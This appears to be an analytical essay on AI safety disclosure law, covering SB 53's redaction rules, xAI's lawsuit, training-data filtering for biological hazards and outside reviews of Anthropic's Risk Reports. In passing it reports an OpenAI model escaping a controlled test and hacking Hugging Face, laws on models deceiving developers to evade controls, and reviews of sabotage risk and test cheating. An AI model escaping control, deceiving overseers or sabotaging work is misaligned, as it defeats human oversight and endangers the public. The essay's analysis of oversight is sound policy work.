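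The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive. California and its supporters want the most lenient test, which courts apply to factual and uncontroversial statements about a product. Bernal applied an intermediate test, which requires a state to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but he needed more evidence on whether the law was broader than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough.

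xAI is on firmer ground when it argues that the average customer cares more about how a model performs than about its sources. But the average customer is not the only reader. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology mentions financial advisers who have to explain their tools to clients, and companies that could be liable for copyright or privacy violations if they use the wrong model.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains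 in force, and the lower-court case is on hold.

The appeal decides only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but the legal test the court applies could matter far more than the result. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts say that a broad ruling on free speech could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in other states. A ruling for xAI on property or vagueness grounds would probably do less damage to those laws.

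### Data that teaches a model dangerous biology

Trade secrecy protects the company that owns the information, so the company can waive that protection, and a government that takes a secret can pay the company for it. Neither waiver nor payment resolves an information hazard, because the people at risk are outside the company. A developer that loses the argument about trade secrets may therefore still have a good reason to withhold some details.

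The commercial and safety reasons for keeping training data secret overlap in biology. If a developer finds that one dataset greatly improves a model's ability to solve laboratory problems, rivals, including those that make drugs, would like to know which dataset it is. A malicious user could train an open model on the same data. The Frontier Model Forum puts such data in its most private tier, but a company with no interest in safety would keep it secret too.

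Developers can also remove hazardous data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with filtering and some without. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The filter searched the data for terms associated with dangerous biology, then used a classifier, a small AI model that sorts documents, to judge the flagged ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and showed no loss on unrelated tasks.

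The researchers then tried to undo the protection by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The protection held for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier methods withstood. This is good evidence for filtering, especially if a developer plans to release the weights. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training data, so the computing required would not deter a serious attacker, whose main difficulty would be finding the text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They were also far smaller than frontier models, which might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

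*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the research and advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that filtering certain material out of training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for biological and similar weapons, and that nobody can tell whether a developer has done this unless it discloses its data. The experiment did not show that filtering is the best safeguard. The second point is right, although a reader needs much less than full disclosure to tell whether the data was filtered.

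Naming the categories of training data that a developer filtered out is hardly hazardous, because an attacker could discover the resulting gap in the model's knowledge by asking it a few questions. OpenAI's 2025 model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models mentioned filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Such a disclosure might lead someone to choose a different model, but this attention hazard is small, and the switch may even be a benefit if the other model has better safeguards.

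More detailed information could be hazardous. A complete list of filter terms could lead readers to the dangerous literature, and it would help someone disguise a document to get it past the filter. The removed documents would give an attacker a ready-made training set. A developer can withhold both and still publish the share of documents it removed and the model's scores with and without the filter. If the filter worked, the model should do badly on questions about biological weapons and normally on the rest of biology. Those scores are better evidence than the developer's statement that it filtered its data.

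AB 2013 requires developers to state the purpose of any cleaning of their training data. A developer that removed text about pathogens for safety reasons may therefore already have to say so, since it could hardly describe that purpose fully otherwise.

### Is safety a pretext?

Critics suspect that companies cite safety to protect their commercial interests. They can point to the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, in which OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding how it built the dataset, the model's size and the training method. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. But OpenAI stated both reasons openly, which is better than using safety as a pretext.

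xAI's lawsuit is a different case, because its motion relies on property, speech and vagueness and does not claim that disclosure would endanger the public. Safety campaigners are in fact on the other side. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both sponsored SB 53, joined the brief for California, as did Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's dangers. If a developer did claim that a high-level summary was hazardous, it would have to explain what these people had missed.

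Secrecy reveals a company's motive only when safety and commerce would lead it to make different choices:

| Detail | Useful to an attacker? | Valuable to a rival? | What secrecy suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset that greatly raised biology scores | Yes | Yes | Nothing, since both motives would lead to it |
| Documents that a safety filter removed | Yes | Little | Concern for safety |
| Shares of web text, code and mathematics | No | Yes | Commercial interest |
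| Dates of collection | No | Little | Carelessness, embarrassment or fear of lawsuits |

A company that cites safety for withholding the information in the third or fourth row is probably using it as a pretext. A company that withholds all four rows has given no evidence that it chose what to withhold based on hazard. If safety were the motive, it would probably withhold the dangerous details and publish more of the rest.

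A model's age is another clue to whether secrecy about its training data is meant to protect commercial value or public safety. Commercial value fades as competitors catch up, but instructions for making a dangerous biological agent can stay dangerous for decades. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 to the public in March 2024. If it still refuses to describe that model's data sources, protecting the model from theft can't be the reason, and any competitive advantage must be shrinking. A company that cites a hazard to justify secrecy about an old model should be able to name the field it is worried about.

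Fear of lawsuits is hard to distinguish from concern for trade secrets because both lead developers to withhold their training data sources. A developer that scraped pirated books has a strong incentive to call its list of sources proprietary. An outside reviewer who saw the list in confidence could tell whether it contained an unusual source worth protecting or an obvious one that the developer would rather not admit to using.

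A company's claim that a detail is hazardous can be true even if the company has a bad motive for making it. The documents removed by a safety filter, for example, would be dangerous to publish even if the company cared only about its share price. Motive matters most when nobody outside the company can examine the detail, because the public then has only the company's word that it is dangerous.

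## Redaction clauses in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

AB 2013 does not require a developer to disclose that it left a detail out of its training-data summary. SB 53 is stricter about safety documents: a developer that redacts part of one must tell readers what kind of information is missing and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. But this rule helps readers only if the detail was in the original document, and SB 53 leaves most decisions about what to include to the developer.

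### Who must publish what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would exceed the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26.

Most of the safety duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliated companies. A smaller company with an equally powerful model has to publish only seven facts, none of them a test result: the company's website, a way to get in touch, the model's release date, its languages, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The business associations that wanted the bill amended complained about this gap, citing the Chinese company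 DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a risky model. Newsom's working group had made the same point.

A large developer publishes two documents. The first, a frontier AI framework, must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside testers and the security of unreleased weights. A developer that doesn't follow its framework violates the act. The second, a transparency report, comes out with each new or substantially modified frontier model and can form part of a model report. It contains the seven basic facts and summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the framework required.

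A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if it involves the model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

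### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers also assess models they use only internally, and send summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

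The California Public Records Act normally lets anyone ask for government documents, but SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports. The legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Officials may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That power doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, which the office must restrict to staff who need to know. From January 2027, the public will get a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

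California may not hear about some serious incidents. Any unauthorized access to model weights counted as a critical safety incident in the version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed in July. In the final act, it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test in the summer of 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face. If nobody was physically hurt, the incident probably falls outside most of the definition. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring during training and testing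 for conduct that could breach another organization's security.

### What the redaction clause permits

California's redaction clause, section 22757.12(f) of the Business and Professions Code, allows a redaction only if it is "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey federal or state law.

The listed grounds for redaction do not include avoiding embarrassment or keeping a test accurate, although accuracy is a good reason to hide questions from companies that might train on them. A developer that wants to black out test questions therefore has to argue that they are hazardous or a trade secret. The trade secret argument covers only the developer's own secrets, and private tests often belong to an outside group such as SecureBio. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points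 out that developers often use other companies' proprietary information under nondisclosure agreements. Such an agreement is a contract and not a "federal or state law", so it may not justify a redaction.

The act doesn't define "necessary". On the most natural reading, a redaction is necessary only if publication would cause real harm and a smaller redaction wouldn't prevent it, so a developer could black out the name of a dangerous laboratory step but not the whole page it appears on. A looser reading would allow any redaction that is reasonably useful. Courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors the strict reading because the main purpose is disclosure. But a judge would have to estimate how much publishing a sentence would raise the chance of an attack, and honest experts' estimates can differ by a factor of several hundred. The requirement will probably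 prevent redactions unrelated to a permitted ground, such as hiding a low score to avoid bad publicity, but do little to limit overly cautious ones.

The developer must also describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception makes sense, because an attacker could learn from a note reading "name of the most useful pathogen for this purpose" that the model had found one. Developers could also use the exception as an excuse to say almost nothing, though its wording limits this. A company that redacts a passage for public safety may keep the description vague for the same reason, but not to avoid criticism.

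Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The act doesn't say when the five years begin, though publication is the obvious date.

### Whether an official can demand the original

SB 53 does not give any official the right to see the unredacted text on request. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the attorney general redacted records and let the attorney general ask for the full versions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

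The attorney general can still get the text in other ways. SB 53 leaves existing legal powers intact, including investigative subpoenas like the one Attorney General Rob Bonta served on OpenAI in September 2026. He can also request documents in a lawsuit against a developer. The five-year rule is useful mainly because it keeps the evidence available for these purposes.

An employee could also reveal an improper redaction. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the act and report it to the attorney general or a federal authority. The company may not prohibit these reports by contract or punish employees for making them. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover an outside tester who has seen the unredacted document.

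All these routes depend on someone already being suspicious. A right to inspect documents on request would let officials make routine checks, which deter abuse even if they are infrequent. If officials compared one report in five, chosen at random, with its original, a company that hid an embarrassing result in each of ten reports would have only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check.

### One biological test, reported three ways

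An invented case shows how the clause works. A large developer gives its new model a 120-question biology test on which qualified biologists average 54%. The model scores 58% with ordinary prompts and 71% with a special prompting method, and the company's framework raises the risk level at 60%. The draft report gives all these figures, describes the prompting method and names the stage of laboratory work where the model helped most.

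To comply with the clause, the company publishes the figures and blacks out two passages. It explains in a note that one names a stage of laboratory work and the other describes a prompting method, and that either could help someone misuse the model. The company keeps the full draft for five years. If it also wants to keep the prompting method from competitors, it should cite trade secrets as a second ground.

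A less careful company blacks out the entire passage, writes "redacted for safety and commercial reasons" beside it and deletes the draft after a year. This breaks the clause in several ways. The company didn't need to hide the number of questions or the biologists' score, because neither would help an attacker. It didn't say what kind of information it removed or which reason applies to which part. It also should have kept the draft.

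A third company never puts the passage in its report. It writes that it tested the model for biological risks and that its safeguards reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

| | Proper redaction | Improper redaction | Brief summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do readers learn that the model passed 60%? | Yes | No | No |
| Can they see that something is missing? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must the company explain the gap? | Yes, and it does | Yes, but it gives only a vague label | No |
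| Must it keep the missing text? | Yes, and it does | Yes, but it deletes the text | No |
| Has it violated SB 53? | No | Yes | Probably not, if the statement about safeguards is reasonable |

The third company's readers know the least, but its legal position is much better than the second company's. The act sets no minimum length or content, and developers are encouraged but explicitly not required to follow the industry's best practices in these reports. Bonta might still argue that a sentence without a single result is not a summary of "results".

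### How summaries came into the law

Earlier drafts left less room for this. In July 2025 the bill required developers to describe their safety procedures "in specific detail" and to publish the results of their risk assessments, not summaries of them. Developers would also have had to say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments and whether they had restricted what outside testers could tell the public or the government. By September these requirements had gone. (One change went the other way: lawmakers lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50.)

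In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. This is consistent with the business associations' letter to the committee, in which they thanked lawmakers for reducing the level of detail in the framework and for changing the transparency reports to summaries. They also complained about having to justify redactions, but the reduced detail in the framework had already made this problem much smaller, because companies only have to justify redacting information they have written down.

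Summaries do have advantages over complete test reports, which would be long and heavily redacted and would create more chances to publish something hazardous by mistake. Some companies also publish far more than the law requires, but SB 53 makes doing so legally riskier than publishing a brief summary. Suppose Bonta could successfully challenge 5% of visible redactions but only 1% of omissions, because omissions are harder to notice. At the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, each redaction would carry an expected cost of up to $50,000 and each omission up to $10,000. Both sums are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but its lawyers would still have a reason to prefer the omission.

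### Whether the ban on misleading statements closes the gap

SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, which covers some omissions. If the company in the example published only the 58% score and wrote that the model had stayed below the danger threshold, the score would be accurate but readers would draw the wrong conclusion. The act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but a company that knew about the 71% score could hardly use that defense.

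The ban is less effective against vague statements. "Our safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level" is a judgement, and the attorney general could prove it misleading only by showing that no reasonable developer could have reached it on the evidence. A company that says less therefore gives the attorney general less to challenge. The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but it has little force against them because they are not subject to the act's civil penalty.

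New York's original law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, addressed omissions directly. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) prohibits developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the required documents. California's ban does not require that the developer act knowingly, so each law would cover some conduct that the other does not.

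California's SB 53 requires developers to keep information they redact for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep the test records behind a summary. A developer could write a short, bland summary, discard the records and leave investigators with little to check it against. New York's original RAISE Act required developers to keep enough information about their tests for third parties to repeat them, both while the model was in use and for five years afterwards.

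A developer could use SB 53 to reassure readers by making a binding promise about its reports. If it promised in its framework that every report would give the number of questions, the experts' score and the result that would raise the risk level, omitting any of these would violate the framework and therefore the act. The developer could later withdraw the promise, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. However, the companies most willing to make this promise are probably the ones whose reports need it least.

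### How other laws divide the information

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act let developers redact the public version of their safety protocols and gave officials a way to check the redactions. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, SB 1047 required a developer to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was available. The RAISE Act let New York's attorney general and emergency services division see the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer had to "grant access", which could have meant showing officials the document without giving them a copy that could be stolen.

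The original RAISE Act would have given officials more information than SB 53 does, but the public less in some ways. It allowed redactions for trade secrets, public safety, privacy and legally protected information, but didn't require developers to describe or justify them. It also required developers to publish their protocol, but not the results for each model.

That text became law in December 2025 but never took effect in its original form. New York amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach more closely, including on transparency reports, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

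Illinois added the independent audits that California had dropped. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after the state House passed it unanimously. The law takes most of its structure from California's SB 53, but it also requires large developers to have a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The state will get the full audit report, and the public will get a summary. An auditor can notice that a developer's published summary left out an important result, which no one can do by reading the summary alone. But the audits check compliance, so an auditor may have to accept a vague summary if the law permits it.

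The European Union relies most heavily on confidential disclosure. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a much fuller account of their safety framework and of each model's risks than they give the public. They publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The European rules presume that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would be covered by them but not by SB 53.

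| Law | What the public sees | What officials see | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Redacted safety records | The same, and the full versions on request | Third-party audit |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Framework and summaries of risk assessments, with any redactions explained | Incident reports and summaries about internal use; no right to the unredacted text | None required |
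| RAISE Act, original text | Redacted safety protocol | Nearly unredacted protocol on request | None required |
| RAISE Act, amended (from January 2027) | Framework and transparency reports, much as in California | Incident reports and other confidential safety reports | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, transparency reports and a summary of each audit | Incident reports and the full audit report | Yearly audit from 2028 |
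| EU Code of Practice | Summarized framework and model report, where necessary | Much fuller versions of both | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

The state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in the state, wherever the company is based. OpenAI has already written a single governance framework to match the requirements of all three states. If other companies do the same, a detail that one state makes them publish will be public everywhere, so the strictest state will in effect set the disclosure rule for all three.

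States could also share confidential reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. This would help states that lack the staff to collect the reports themselves, but it would also mean more people could leak them. Sharing therefore suits incident reports, which other states may need to act on, better than detailed descriptions of a model's weaknesses.

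### The first year under SB 53

Anthropic's two Risk Reports from 2026 are the clearest published examples of how a large developer redacts safety information. The clause covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act, so it may not apply to every passage in the reports, but they are a useful test of its wording. The note on the security control redacted from the February report cites public safety, which is roughly what the clause requires. The redacted appendix also needed a sentence of description, because its heading gives the subject of the missing text but not the kind of information removed.

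The August report, which hides its caveats on six unnamed controls, is a harder case. Readers know the character of the missing text, because they know it describes limits on the controls. Naming the controls would tell a thief where to start, so the exception for descriptions that would themselves cause harm probably allows the report to leave them unnamed. Only someone with the original could properly judge this redaction, because readers of the published version can't tell whether the caveats are trivial or alarming.

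California has investigated and sued OpenAI over safety incidents, not redactions. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with the Hugging Face incident and widened to other cybersecurity risks at OpenAI. The department said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

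These are allegations, and a court hearing a case about safeguards may never decide what makes a redaction necessary. But the investigation shows that California can demand information from a developer without a special clause in SB 53. However, the inquiry followed an incident that was already public, and a misleading summary that had caused no visible harm would be much less likely to prompt a subpoena.

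### Is the law strong enough?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued before the law took effect that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well.

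The business associations objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. A grace period would be reasonable for a missing release date but not for redactions, because a developer could black out whatever it liked and restore the text only if someone complained. The $1 million maximum is also modest. It is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it, and lawmakers had already cut it from $10 million.

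Anthropic supported the bill for competitive reasons as well as safety ones. It told the committee that without a legal requirement, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing incentives to cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete. SB 53 requires a company to publish something, but it does much less to prevent a gradual decline in detail, since a company could shorten its reports every year and still comply.

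Supporters of a light approach reply that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against letting officials see the unredacted documents, because a right of inspection wouldn't go out of date when the tests changed. The choice matters beyond these states, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

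In their November 2026 guide for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify what they say. The statute does much more to let companies design their practices than to let government verify their claims. The guide treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and calls for a stronger outside evaluation system. Its list of contributors also shows how small the pool of qualified people is. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, has since joined Anthropic, and another of the guide's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

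The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge a law that had been in force for a month. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that he expected audits might return under California's next governor. Bills in Congress would also require audits, but none has become law. No American state will require a developer to show an independent reviewer what it left out of a published safety report until the first Illinois audits in 2028.

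## Letting outsiders check what the public cannot see

Until the Illinois audits begin, most outsiders can see the hidden parts of an American developer's safety report only if the developer lets them. Several developers have given outsiders access, on very different terms. The public then gets an attestation, in which the reviewer confirms having seen the withheld material and gives a conclusion about it. Under the STREAM standard, developers can provide an attestation in place of hazardous details, so its reliability matters.

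### What makes an attestation believable

A reviewer needs access to the test records or the people who ran the tests, as well as the blacked-out passages. A hidden sentence may accurately report the result of a bad test, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the sentence alone. The reviewer also has to be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion or say that it couldn't reach one. It shouldn't depend so heavily on the developer's money or goodwill that it would approve a poor report to keep them.

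A rough calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose that 20% of redacted reports hide something that would change a reader's mind. A strict reviewer approves 95% of the sound reports but only 10% of the others. Once it has approved a report, the chance that the report hides something important is

(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

If a more lenient reviewer approves 60% of the bad reports, the chance that a report it approves is bad is about 14%. Readers can't measure these rates, but they learn something when a reviewer refuses to approve a report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Scheming research* that it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That is not a finding against the model, but it makes Apollo's statements about other models more believable.

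### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, sets rules for redacting the company's Risk Reports and for having outsiders review them. Anthropic says it will aim to keep redactions to a minimum, and it lists four reasons for making them. They are broader than the grounds in SB 53:

| Anthropic's reason | Closest ground in SB 53 |
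|---|---|
| Legal compliance, including contracts with other companies | Federal or state law, which probably does not include a contract |
| Intellectual property, including "other confidential business information" | Trade secrets |
| Public safety | Public safety, cybersecurity or national security |
| Personal privacy | None, unless a law requires the redaction |

Anthropic's list is also open-ended, unlike California's. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

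Outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. A report is significantly redacted if, because of what was removed, a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with its conclusions.

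The first condition doesn't cover the danger most likely to lead to redactions. If a model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research, Anthropic could redact its report heavily without having to invite a reviewer.

A report meets the second condition if Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, decides that it is significantly redacted. All of them either answer to Anthropic or oversee it. Employees provide a further check, because at least 200 of them receive the full text and could object. Until July, Anthropic had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Having fewer readers makes a leak less likely, but also makes an objection less likely.

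The trust can also ask for a review when the two conditions aren't met. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it had not asked for one of the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic hid caveats on six security controls.

Anthropic sets fairly strict requirements for reviewers. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The organization's income and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic cannot legally share or must withhold to preserve its legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

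Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers. This lets a biologist review the biology, but a weakness in one section can undermine a claim in another. For example, a reviewer who sees only the evidence about biology filters can't tell whether a thief could steal the model's weights and avoid the filters.

### METR's verdict on five redactions

The policy sets out four questions for reviewers about redactions, and METR has already answered them in practice. In its first such review, METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. Its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covers a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might, on its own initiative, tamper with an organization's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

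| Question | METR's answer in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| What is the general nature and extent of the redactions? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Are the stated reasons right? | Broadly, though one label was too narrow |
| Do the redactions balance the company's interests against the public's? | Yes, though Anthropic could release part of one passage at little cost |
| Does the hidden text matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

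Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property. METR accepted these labels, but added that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth passage "public safety", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security". Operational security means keeping an organization's working methods from people who could exploit them, so readers would have learned from the longer label that the passage also concerned Anthropic's defences.

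The commercially sensitive passage might not meet SB 53's grounds for redaction. The law allows redactions for trade secrets, which can include an unannounced price or a list of customers as well as an invention or a design. A fact that would merely put customers off is also commercially sensitive, but it would probably not qualify, because the harm to the company wouldn't come from a rival using it. METR, unlike the public, knows which kind of fact the passage contains.

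METR also applied a different test from California's. It considered whether publication would disadvantage Anthropic without telling the public much. SB 53 allows a redaction only if it is necessary to protect one of the listed interests, so an unimportant fact that is not a trade secret would have to stay in. The law may not apply to this report, since Anthropic says it uses separate documents to meet legal requirements that go beyond its policy. Even so, a careful reviewer can approve a redaction that the statute would not allow.

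### What METR learned in private

Anthropic's answers to METR's questions changed METR's assessment more than the five hidden passages did. METR first recorded a "significant issue" with the information on whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. It reduced the issue to "minor" after Anthropic described its automated scan of the tasks and the human checks that followed. METR also dropped two minor criticisms, one after Anthropic explained why the model's refusals had changed and the other after METR learned that the model generally does write down its reasoning when it cheats on a certain test.

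Some answers reflected less well on Anthropic. The company told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had used a flawed method, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more likely to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also learned that the automated scan had failed on 4% of the training tasks.

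METR says in its review where private information affected its opinion, so readers know what they are taking on trust. It judged the five gaps in Anthropic's report that readers could already see, but did not assess whether the report should have included the private information that changed METR's ratings.

The review also improved the public record. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR published reviews of both versions of the report, and METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original. Publishing both is good practice, because someone who saw only the corrected version might think the report had needed no correction.

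### A review with nothing redacted

Two months later METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that contained no redactions to comment on. In it, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the section still relied substantially on unpublished material, including the survey itself, internal tests, and monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up.

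METR saw the survey questions in confidence. The most important one asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer, so sixteen such answers could not show that the risk was very low.

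Five employees at first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them for clarification. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was fifteen employees who did not believe this and one who had not answered. The difference is small, but readers of the public report could not have found it.

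METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the published evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

This section could not have counted as "significantly redacted" under Anthropic's policy, because the definition applies only to information that redactions remove. The rule that makes a review compulsory therefore does not cover omissions, and neither does SB 53's redaction clause. Once a review is under way, though, the policy gives the reviewer a better question, whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks. METR recorded the miscounted answer under that question, and the four questions about redactions would not have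 revealed it.

### Who can stop or change a review

METR carried out both of these reviews under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive details and could also veto publication altogether. It did not use the veto. In March METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how the model's training had changed, and in May it removed nothing. Other reviews have had quite different terms:

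| Review | What the company could do | What the reviewer could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's reports, March and May 2026 | Remove sensitive text or veto the review | That text had been removed |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review the post and withhold approval | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR on four companies, 2026 | Redact its own information or leave the project | Which redactions were highly relevant to METR's conclusions |
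| METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI, summer 2026 | Redact the public summary | Nothing specific about the redactions |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

A veto mainly deprives the public of warnings. A favorable review remains almost as believable, because a company has little reason to block one. Anthropic reduced the risk of suppressed warnings by letting METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people could have asked about it if nothing had appeared. A reviewer might still soften its criticism to avoid a veto. A company could also hire several reviewers and publish only the review it liked best. If three reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of missing a serious problem, the chance that at least one would miss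 it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Anthropic's policy promises better terms for a full review under its rules. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

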